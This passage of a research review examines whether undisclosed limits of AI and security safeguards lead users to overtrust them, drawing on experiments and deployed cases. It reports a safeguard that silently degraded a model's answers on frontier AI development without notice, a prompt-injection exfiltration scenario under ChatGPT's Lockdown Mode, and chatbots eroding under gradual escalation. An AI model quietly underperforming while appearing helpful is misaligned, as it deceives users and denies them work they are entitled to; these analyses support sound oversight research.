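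People responded to control over publication and neglected what could happen afterwards, which they didn't control. A privacy setting can work the same way if it lets users choose who first receives a photo but not who copies it. The experiments are good evidence for a change in behaviour, because participants actually gave out personal information. They are weaker evidence about the effect of disclosing a safeguard's limits, because nobody hid the limit from the participants and the researchers did not test whether pointing it out would have made them more careful.

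In *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Nicolas Christin, Serge Egelman and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to offer people money to download and run a program on their home computers. They did not explain what the program did or give people any way to tell that it was harmless. They raised the payment each week. Of those who viewed the task, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% ran it for a dollar. As the payment rose, the program attracted more people who understood the danger.

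Much of the risk-taking can therefore be explained without a false belief. Someone who runs an unknown program for a dollar, knowing it may be malicious, hasn't misjudged a boundary, and a fuller explanation would probably not have stopped them. The researchers also found that computers with security software were slightly more likely to have malware, and suggested that risk compensation might be the reason. But they had not assigned the software at random, and people often install a scanner because they have already had an infection, which would produce the same pattern. Participants may also have trusted the marketplace to keep malicious tasks out, although nobody had promised them that it would.

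In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Some employees saw warnings on suspicious emails. Some also landed on a training page when they fell for a simulated attack. The page explained their mistake and how to avoid repeating it.

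The warnings worked well, but employees who received the training page went on to fall for more attacks than those who didn't. One explanation is false security. In a later questionnaire, many employees reported that the page had made them feel safe, or that the company was protecting them from bad emails. An employee who clicks and gets a friendly lesson from the IT department may conclude that somebody is monitoring the inbox and that clicking is not so dangerous.

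Lain and colleagues offer this as a possible reason, but their experiment wasn't designed to separate it from others. Employees could close the page without reading it, and some may have learned mainly that suspicious emails at this company tend to be tests. The questionnaire asked about feelings after the event, and only some people chose to answer. The increase in risky clicks is better established than any explanation for it, because it comes from a large randomized comparison during ordinary work.

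### What each experiment changed

Most of the experiments tested only one part of the claim about undisclosed limits, either what people believed or what risks they took.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups or conditions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The explanation of a tool's limits | Beliefs |
| Raja, the 2009 study | Whether the screen showed the limit | Beliefs |
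| Stransky and colleagues | Whether and how the app announced a protection | Feelings of trust |
| Pennycook and colleagues, first study | Whether some false headlines carried a warning | Beliefs |
| Pennycook and colleagues, second study | The warnings, and whether verified headlines carried a mark | Intended sharing, and beliefs |
| Brandimarte and colleagues | Control over publication | Information people gave away |
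| Christin and colleagues | The payment for taking a risk | Running an unknown program |
| Lain and colleagues | Warnings and training | Clicks and other risky actions |

The two experiments that revealed or hid a security tool's limits measured only people's beliefs. The experiments that recorded risky behaviour varied the protection, the control or the payment, but not what people were told about the limits. Pennycook and colleagues' second study comes closest to combining the two approaches, because the "TRUE" stamps changed what people knew while the warnings on false headlines stayed the same. But it measured what people said they would share, and sharing a false headline mostly harms someone else.

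The results can't be combined to fill the gap. Raja's participants might have believed that a firewall was on without acting differently because of it, and Christin's participants knowingly took a risk. Behaviour can also change without any false belief about coverage, as it did when students became more guarded after losing control over their profiles.

The experiments agree more on what kind of information works. People did well when the information concerned the specific decision they were making and was in front of them as they made it. Raja's prototype showed the network location beside the setting, Lain and colleagues' warnings appeared on the suspicious email, and the "TRUE" stamps marked individual headlines. People did worse with information they had to remember or apply for themselves, including the general rule about fact-checking, the phishing lesson, and the line about websites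 that readers failed to apply to Google. Wu and colleagues' texts also fit this pattern, correcting beliefs about the employers and internet providers they named but not beliefs about viruses.

A researcher could test the whole claim at once by giving everyone the same chatbot with the same safeguard, telling a random half where the safeguard's coverage ends, and counting how often people check an answer before acting on it. Some questions would fall inside the coverage and some outside. If the undisclosed limit causes overtrust, people who learn it should check more often outside the boundary without checking much more inside it. If half of the uninformed users acted on an answer without checking it, and telling people the limit reduced that to 45%, a study with one decision per person would need roughly 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas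 Wu and colleagues had about 35.

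## Studies of people who use AI systems with safeguards

A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment in which researchers told some users of an AI system, but not others, what a safeguard misses. In related studies, researchers have asked people to rate refusals, judge pictures with and without AI labels, work with answers that carry uncertainty marks, and explain what they think a privacy setting does. Because these studies are about AI, their results require less extrapolation than those on firewalls and browsers.

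### Open refusals and quietly weakened answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react when a chatbot refuses. They recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant put two prepared questions to each of four chatbots and rated the answers, giving 3,840 ratings. Each question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking about experiments with household chemicals might imagine being a science teacher planning a lesson or a person hoping to set off a dangerous reaction. For some participants the chatbots answered the innocent questions and refused the malicious ones, and for the rest they did the opposite.

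The refusals came in four styles. Some gave no reason, some explained the reason, and some offered related information instead. The fourth style, which the researchers call partial compliance, is an invisible intervention because the chatbot gave a vague or incomplete answer without saying that anything was missing. The table shows how much each style changed the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

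| Response | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Vague answer, no stated refusal | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Participants clearly preferred the vague answers to the other refusals, and Zheng and colleagues recommend such answers to designers, but the transparency ratings are a reason to hesitate. Participants rated how open the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose, and answers that concealed this decision scored slightly higher than refusals that explained it. The gap was wider among people playing someone with an innocent motive, about half a point according to the published coefficients. Among those playing someone with a malicious motive, the explained refusal scored about a fifth of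 a point higher. Perhaps people who knew they were asking for something harmful were quicker to notice what was missing, in which case invisible interventions are hardest to spot for innocent users, who are not their intended targets.

Participants rated the chatbot's compliance 1.34 points lower for vague answers than for full ones, but 4.18 points lower for refusals without a reason.

The study measured how people react to refusals. It did not measure what they infer from getting an answer, such as whether someone who got a full answer about high-return investments thought the chatbot had checked it for fraud. One result hints at such an inference. The style of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, and the participant's motive accounted for less than 0.1%. Participants may have assumed that if a chatbot answered,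 answering was acceptable, which is close to the folk model "if this were dangerous, it would have refused." But they may just have liked getting what they asked for. Their motives were also pretend and each exchange lasted a single turn, so they had nothing to lose by misjudging an answer.

### Pictures without a label

Better evidence on how people interpret the absence of a warning from a safeguard comes from labels on AI-generated images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether they believed the claim in each. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had images made by people, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated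 image. For a third group, the researchers deliberately got the labelling wrong on a third of the posts.

Such a label shows the picture's origin, not whether the claim beside it is true. A genuine photograph with a false caption therefore carries no label, even when the system works perfectly. The next table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. The effect sizes are approximate and come from the odds ratios in the study's statistical model.

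| Post | Change in correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | Up by about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Down by about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | Down by about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

The labels helped with the problem lawmakers had in mind, but participants became more likely to believe false claims accompanied by ordinary photographs, which is a false sense of security in the strict sense. They also became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

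The experiment can't show why this happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people misread the label as a warning about false claims and took its absence as a sign of truth, much like the implied truth effect. They also suggest that the labels may have drawn people's attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as cropping a photograph or taking it out of context. The second explanation doesn't require people to have a false belief about what the labels cover. It also fits better with the finding that true claims with human-made images gained no credibility, although most of them also appeared without a label. In an earlier experiment with headlines instead of images, Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the material.

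Before the experiment, the researchers held group discussions with 18 people. When they asked how a platform might label AI images, many participants named automatic detection. In practice, most platforms rely largely on users to declare their own AI images. Several also read data stored in the image file, but anyone can remove that data by taking a screenshot, and some participants were surprised that this was so easy. They had pictured a stronger safeguard than the one in use, which the platforms had introduced with little explanation.

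People could distrust the labels and still be swayed by them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% thought they had noticed an unlabeled AI image. Asking users whether they trust a safeguard may therefore miss some of its influence on them.

The participants judged claims but didn't have to act on them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on AI labels, reports that labels saying only that an image was AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with misleading posts. A three-point change in belief could have an even smaller effect on what people share.

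### Unmarked text and confident answers

A chatbot's developer can also highlight the parts of an answer that the model is least sure of, so that users know what to check. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents one such method, warns that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the rest "has been checked, which it has not." The danger is greatest when the model makes the same mistake every time. Many methods estimate uncertainty from how much a model's answers vary, so a consistent mistake looks certain and stays unmarked.

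The concern about false security is a warning about a risk rather than a finding about users, and we found no study that directly measured trust in unmarked text. The closest is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment that compared ways of marking uncertainty. When the marks were on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at catching its errors. With coarser marks, which the study calls relation-level, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They also said they relied on the AI more, although they did not agree with it more often.

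A drop in web searches means people took fewer precautions, a change that few studies of AI users record. They may have searched less because they used the marks as intended, to decide what needed checking, and not because they thought someone had checked the unmarked text. Relying on the marks this way would be a mistake only if they missed too many errors.

Some products might instead put a single confidence rating on the whole answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users about such ratings. One woman took high confidence to mean that the system had done her checking for her: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought the rating meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. Several changed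 their interpretation during the interview.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw right or wrong answers from a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence ratings and sources had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. This is reassuring about mistakes that users discover, but less so about a safeguard's misses, which often go unnoticed. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the confidence rating, so people may already be more careful where they expect the stakes to be high.

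### Learning how a system works

An experiment with a writing assistant suggests that teaching people how a system works, an obvious remedy for overtrust, can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about such tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including that the system filters the language model's suggestions before the writer sees them. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

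Rismani and colleagues expected the people who understood the system better to catch more of its mistakes. Instead, these participants accepted more faulty suggestions per word, and their letters needed more corrections for their length. The researchers suggest overtrust as one possible explanation. The mention of a filter may have contributed, since participants might have assumed that it removed bad grammar, when it actually removed duplicates and blocked content. Nobody asked them whether they had assumed this.

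There are several reasons to treat the result cautiously. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. A pilot with eight people found the opposite difference, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned only how to use the tool and 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how it worked. The longer video may have left people more tired. Their letters were just as good in relevance, flow and tone, and people writing under a time limit may have had higher priorities than finding typing errors.

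Even if the effect is real, it isn't an argument against stating a safeguard's limits, because the longer video described the mechanism without telling people what the filter missed. Saying "The filter does not check spelling" would have been shorter and more useful than explaining how a language model generates candidates, and might have had the opposite effect. Information about protection can reassure people even when it is meant to alert them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 users of AI agents and found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent.

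### Privacy in conversations about mental health

AI users most plainly overestimate their protection when it comes to privacy. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Seven believed that health regulations such as HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, covered these conversations. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business partners, which most chatbot companies are not. Someone who believes this might describe a breakdown to a chatbot, thinking the company must keep it as confidential as a doctor would. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of how companies store or use such data.

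 At least three people must belong to both groups, which means they were sure of the law while unsure what happened to their data.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which also studied people who confide in chatbots, found that those who knew a lot about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. If that holds widely, many people would confide as much as before even after their belief about HIPAA was corrected.

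Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of security and privacy control, including deleting a conversation, opting out of model training and processing data only on the user's own device. They then surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person rated how each of four controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect it to be.

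People valued deletion most, and many didn't understand the more technical controls. Some thought on-device processing meant they could continue a conversation on another device or get faster answers. The option to keep conversations out of model training got the lowest ratings for protection, partly because it alerted people to a use of their data they hadn't considered. The researchers report these effects relative to deletion, so the low ratings don't show that an opt-out made people feel less safe than having no control.

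The same control could reassure some people and alarm others. When asked about chatbots that need no login, some people worried that anybody could get at their conversations, often thinking of a partner or relative picking up the phone. Others, often thinking of the company or the police, were glad that nothing tied the conversations to their name. Both groups were right about the threat they had in mind, but a label such as "private" would not show them which threat the setting addresses.

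About a third of participants (34.2%) questioned whether controls such as deletion would do what the company promised, and 16.7% thought that no control offered meaningful protection. One of them wrote, "The only protection here is protecting your AI girlfriend from your wife." The researchers did not test whether the company really deletes the data, so what looks like undertrust may be justified. A user who wrongly dismisses deletion may leave years of painful conversations on a phone that other people can open.

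But 32.8% said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would help them be more open. This resembles earlier experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in which people revealed more when they controlled publication. Greater openness may be the reason for offering deletion, and it isn't overtrust if deletion works. It becomes risky when someone relies on deletion against a threat it can't address, such as a partner who reads the conversation before it is deleted. Forty people expected to be more open and also doubted that the controls would protect them. However, participants were describing imagined chatbots, and might say more or less to a real one when upset.

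### What parents expect of protections for children

Parents decide whether a child may use a chatbot, but they rarely see the conversations, so they depend heavily on what they believe the safeguards do. According to Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* (2025), OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, and Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, announced that it would stop open-ended chats for people under 18.

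Parents do not seem to trust technology companies much. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey report *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives*, only 27% of parents considered these companies effective at protecting children from harmful content, compared with 41% of children. The share of American parents who were optimistic about AI's role in online safety fell from 52% to 42% over four rounds of the survey.

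People who distrust technology companies can still hold false beliefs about a particular setting. A mother may assume, for example, that the parental controls she has turned on will alert her if her son asks a chatbot about extreme dieting. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed sample exchanges to 24 parents, who were concerned about kinds of interaction that existing controls neglect. The parents wanted to see and adjust what happened in individual conversations. The study shows that the controls cover less than parents want, but not that the parents had believed the controls covered more.

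A limited search found no survey of what parents think chatbot protections do. Researchers could run a simple one by describing ten conversations to parents, asking which would trigger a block or an alert, and comparing the answers with tests of the product. Abu-Salma and Livshits similarly compared people's beliefs about private browsing with what it does. It would also be worth asking the children, since they are the ones talking to the chatbot and are more trusting than their parents.

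### How close these studies come to the missing experiment

Many chatbots already display a warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested such a disclaimer alongside other ways of correcting people's reliance on AI, cites a classroom study in which a disclaimer made students less likely to follow wrong guidance. *PaperTrail* (2026) likewise reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced overreliance, but these methods often took up users' time and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the AI.

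Telling people about a limit can change what they do, but a disclaimer applies equally to every answer and doesn't tell users where a safeguard's coverage ends. It may make users a little more suspicious of everything, including subjects on which the safeguard works well. To correct overtrust without causing undertrust, the developer would have to tell users which subjects need extra care.

The HIPAA interviews are the most direct evidence that people overestimate what safeguards cover, though they concern a law and not a developer's safeguard. The label experiment involves a real safeguard, but the researchers had to infer people's beliefs from their judgements. The evidence that people act on such beliefs consists mainly of fewer web searches and a few more accepted grammar mistakes, and neither involved a safeguard against serious harm. Kwesi and colleagues' participants predicted greater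 openness, but nobody observed it.

The third link, that people held the belief because the limits were not disclosed, has the least support. Höltervennhoff and colleagues varied whether people saw labels, Rismani and colleagues varied how much people learned about a mechanism, and Zheng and colleagues varied the style of refusal. None of these studies kept the safeguard the same while varying whether people knew its limits.

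The label experiment could do so with one more group, whose instructions would include a sentence explaining that the labels don't show whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on whether teaching users about the side effects would prevent them. If the sentence removed the whole three-point effect on false claims with human-made images, a study would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if each person's six judgements of such posts tended to agree. If participants could look up a claim before answering, the study would also show whether the sentence made them check more.

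## How deployed AI systems state or hide their limits

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a hidden safeguard and, a day later, agreed to make it visible. The change was close to an experiment that researchers have yet to run, but nobody measured what users believed before or after it. The public record consists of system cards, help pages, announcements and press reports, which can show that a safeguard has gaps and whether the developer disclosed them. These sources seldom include what users thought the safeguard did, so they can't show on their own that people trusted it too much.

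### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the launch post, the company described safeguards that handed some requests to a weaker model, then Opus 4.8, and promised that users would know whenever this happened. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these fallbacks covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anyone who read only the launch post would have expected a notice whenever a safeguard limited Fable 5's help.

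Section 1.5 of the model's 319-page system card described one more safeguard. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted most of it on his blog. The safeguard applied to "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines, which carry out the first and largest stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads training across many machines; and designing specialised chips. On these requests Fable 5 would answer less well than it could, without switching models or showing a notice.

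Anthropic named three ways of doing this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, here to make it less useful for one kind of work. Zvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a later line in which Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". An engineer who asked how to split a training run across several hundred chips might therefore have received a friendly, plausible answer that proposed a slower design than Fable 5 could have produced, and paid for the wasted computing time without suspecting anything.

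Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If each sent an average amount of traffic, and together they accounted for all the affected requests, Fable 5 would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. The true share was likely lower, because organisations that train models probably send far more traffic than average. Those organisations could not calculate the share from the published figures.

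Press accounts often described the safeguard's target more loosely than the system card did. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic had planned to degrade the model for users trying to train competing models, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, opened by describing a limit on AI research. The system card defined the target by what a user asked for, so a student with no plans to compete could have triggered the safeguard by asking about chip design, and much AI research would have fallen outside it.

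Anthropic had stated that the safeguard existed and roughly what it covered, but users had no way to tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

### Two days in June

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically ..." as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Other critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies promote safety fears to justify monopolies.

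Anthropic reversed its decision late on Wednesday. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see a notice, as with requests about biology and cybersecurity. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in a second post. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard is harder to probe this way, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

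This reason is coherent, and it means that making the safeguard visible left some innocent users with a weaker model, because Anthropic had to block more broadly. But those users would know about the switch and could respond to it, for example by reporting an error they would otherwise have missed. On the Wednesday after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. The mistake was obvious, the writer published it, and by the time the article appeared the question got a normal answer. If a hidden safeguard had misfired on the same question, the writer might have seen only a mediocre paragraph about protein. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim of very few false positives, and Anthropic would have received fewer complaints from which to learn that the claim was wrong.

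When a safeguard is visible, outsiders can also measure how much it lowers a model's scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks. If the safeguard had been hidden, it would still have lowered scores on the affected tasks, and testers could have mistaken its effect for a weakness of the model.

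The recorded reaction was distrust. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, joked that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when scientists asked for help with AI research on Alzheimer's disease. His example went well beyond those in the system card, but a scientist who got a poor answer could not have ruled out the safeguard as the cause. People who hear of an invisible safeguard may well overestimate how much it covers and so distrust good answers.

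The critics had read about the safeguard, so their objections don't refute the claim that undisclosed limits cause overtrust among people who haven't been told about them. Until the news spread, engineers may have trusted Fable 5's advice on chip design more than they should have. That would be overtrust in the model, though, and not in a safeguard. The safeguard was meant to slow down other AI developers, and nobody was relying on it for their own protection. The public critics were also mostly specialists, who had more reason than most users to care about this kind of request.

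Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. The changelog records that the company replaced its description of the first version, but a section on the model's welfare still mentions "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user might have noticed. Readers who want the original figures and methods now have to rely on other people's copies.

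### What two help pages tell users

OpenAI took a more open approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. It announced the mode for businesses and other organisations in February (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June, five days before the release of Fable 5.

Lockdown Mode targets only the last step of a prompt injection attack, in which the user's data leaves ChatGPT. Malicious instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI states on the mode's help page that it does not change ChatGPT's memory, stop users from uploading files or sharing conversations, or affect whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. In workplaces where an administrator manages the accounts, the mode does not automatically turn off every connected app. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's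 coding assistant. OpenAI warns that data may escape through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

A programmer might turn on Lockdown Mode before working with a client's confidential code. If she then gives Codex access to the internet, the mode will not prevent a malicious instruction on a web page from making Codex send that code to an attacker. The help page warns of this, but the launch announcement links to that page without including the warning.

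Anthropic's current help page on fallbacks, which covers Fable 5 and its two successors, now lists frontier model development beside cybersecurity and biology, with examples such as distributed training infrastructure and chip design. In June, the company had described this subject deep in a system card. Anthropic also admits on the help page that the blocks are "intentionally broad", tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity, advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable, and asks people to report requests blocked by mistake.

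| | Stated coverage | Stated gaps | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, at launch | Three examples in the system card | None, beyond an assurance that most coding work was unaffected | Nothing |
| Fable's fallbacks, on the current help page | A list of subjects | Harmless requests that it blocks, but not harmful ones that it misses | A notice and a label in Claude's apps |
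| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | A list of restricted features | Several, including Codex and misleading instructions in files | A label showing that the mode is on |

On its page, Anthropic focuses on harmless requests that are blocked by mistake. It gives no figure for harmful requests that get through and does not warn that some do. It compares classifiers' error rates when explaining how it bills for blocked requests, but mentions only false positives. A reader could easily conclude that the system stops every request on the list. Anthropic is more forthcoming in the system card, where it writes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

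The omission matters less to ordinary users, because these safeguards protect other people from misuse. But a hospital or government department deciding how far to rely on the classifiers needs to know how often they fail, and would have to look in much longer documents to find out. Lockdown Mode protects the person who turns it on, so OpenAI had more reason to list its gaps where that person might look.

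Publishing a safeguard's gaps doesn't ensure that users understand them. The limits of private browsing are also public, and many of its users misunderstand them. The label in ChatGPT's message box shows only that Lockdown Mode is on, and readers need to know terms such as "data exfiltration" to understand the help page. That page is strong evidence of what OpenAI disclosed, but it doesn't show how many people have read it or what they expect from the mode.

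OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels put a warning nearer to the decision. One appears, with an explanation of the risks, on the screen where a programmer gives Codex internet access. Experiments on other tools suggest that information works best there. But OpenAI labels only a short list of features, and plans to remove each label once it has reduced the risk enough. A feature may therefore lack a label because OpenAI has made it safer or because it was never on the list. If users respond as people did to unlabelled headlines, they may assume that both kinds of feature are safe.

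### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT may correctly direct someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers had failed to block some content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

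This boundary depends on the length of the conversation, not its subject. A user who tests the safeguard early will find that it works, and has no obvious reason to expect a different result three hours later. An early correct response could make the later failure more dangerous, because the user has seen the system recognise a crisis and may assume it still will. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but that isn't a warning that the protection may have weakened.

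OpenAI's statement was unusually frank but gave no failure rate. Its May 2026 follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It did not give the rates before or after. If the first figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share must have started at two-thirds or less, since it can't exceed 100%. A rise from 60% to 90% would fit, but so would one from 20% to 30%. OpenAI had designed these tests to be difficult, so the results would not describe ordinary conversations.

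Earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cited OpenAI's report that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. A system that already succeeds 95% of the time can't improve by half on the same test, so this figure and the 50% improvement must come from different tests or different versions of the model. The 50% improvement alone doesn't show how much risk remained, and a parent who saw only the 95% figure might think the problem was nearly solved.

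The follow-up also described a remedy for risks that emerge across separate conversations. A model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later chats. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make protection carry over between chats, so someone who mentioned suicide in one chat might have lost that protection by opening another. The company still calls detecting gradually emerging risk a long-term challenge.

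Other chatbots share ChatGPT's weakness. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and gradually led conversations from distress towards planning an attack. Chatbots often gave more dangerous answers as the conversation continued, although Anthropic's Claude consistently refused. Because the researchers steered the conversations, the test shows that several products can fail this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do so with real teenagers.

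A safeguard for distressed users can also vary by product. Fable 5's system card reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely corrected this on its own claude.ai service by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. Another company's app may send the same model different instructions, so someone who confides in that app may not get the corrected behaviour. Anthropic disclosed the problem in the card's opening summary, where an app's developer might see it, but its users almost certainly would not.

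### Advice that overstates other protections

A chatbot can also give people false security about something other than itself. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) considered this a pressing concern in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, because people whose partners monitor or harass them through technology increasingly turn to chatbots for help. The team, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

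The researchers collected questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, and checked 268 answers against guidance from organisations that support survivors. They rated 86% of the answers as imperfect, meaning they fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 81%. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialised chatbots did no better than the general ones.

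Many of the errors overstated what a security tool protects against. In 21 cases a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment, none of which it stops. All four chatbots also recommended encrypted messaging apps such as Signal, often without warning that encryption doesn't help if an abusive partner can open the phone. A woman who followed this advice might use Signal to arrange a meeting with a lawyer while her husband read the messages on her phone.

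Missing warnings were even more common. In 80 cases the chatbots did not mention that changing a password or removing spyware could lead an abuser to escalate. In 88 they did not advise the survivor to collect evidence without alerting the abuser. None of the models refused to answer these questions, so a survivor would have had little sign that a warning was missing.

Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate five answers each. Aimee, which gave the most unsafe answers, received the highest average rating for confidence, 2.35 out of 3, and its advice seemed the easiest to follow. Participants rated answers that experts considered perfect no differently from the others, but there were only 22 such answers, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

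This is closer to evidence about users' beliefs than anything in the companies' records, but it does not show overtrust in a safeguard. Participants rated how confident they felt about following the advice. A survivor might feel sure she could install a VPN and still doubt it would protect her, and 54 of the comments did question whether a solution was reliable. Participants also judged answers to someone else's question and did not have to act on them.

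The models are now old, and each gave a single answer with no follow-up, so current chatbots may do better. But the researchers had told the general models to put the survivor's safety first, which most people would not think to do. In a related study of 900 ordinary security questions, described on NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, the answers again appeared to overstate what technology could do. Prakash and colleagues say organisations that recommend a chatbot should also state its limitations. A survivor who hears about Ruth from a hotline may reasonably assume that experts have checked its answers, although Ruth's developers had not disclosed how they adapted the underlying model.

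The specialised chatbots also failed to protect survivors from abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions in the collection that appeared to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner. An abuser could therefore get help from a product whose name and purpose suggest that it supports survivors.

### An assistant that asks permission for some things

Mistakes by AI agents can be harder to catch than bad advice, because an agent may act before the user has seen anything. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wajo AI tested its own assistant, Fo, which sends emails, makes bookings and spends money for people. The researchers built a simulated world of businesses and acquaintances with traps in it. In one, a user asks Fo to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft without having approved sending it.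 Each trap had a matching task in which going ahead was correct, so an assistant could not score well by refusing everything.

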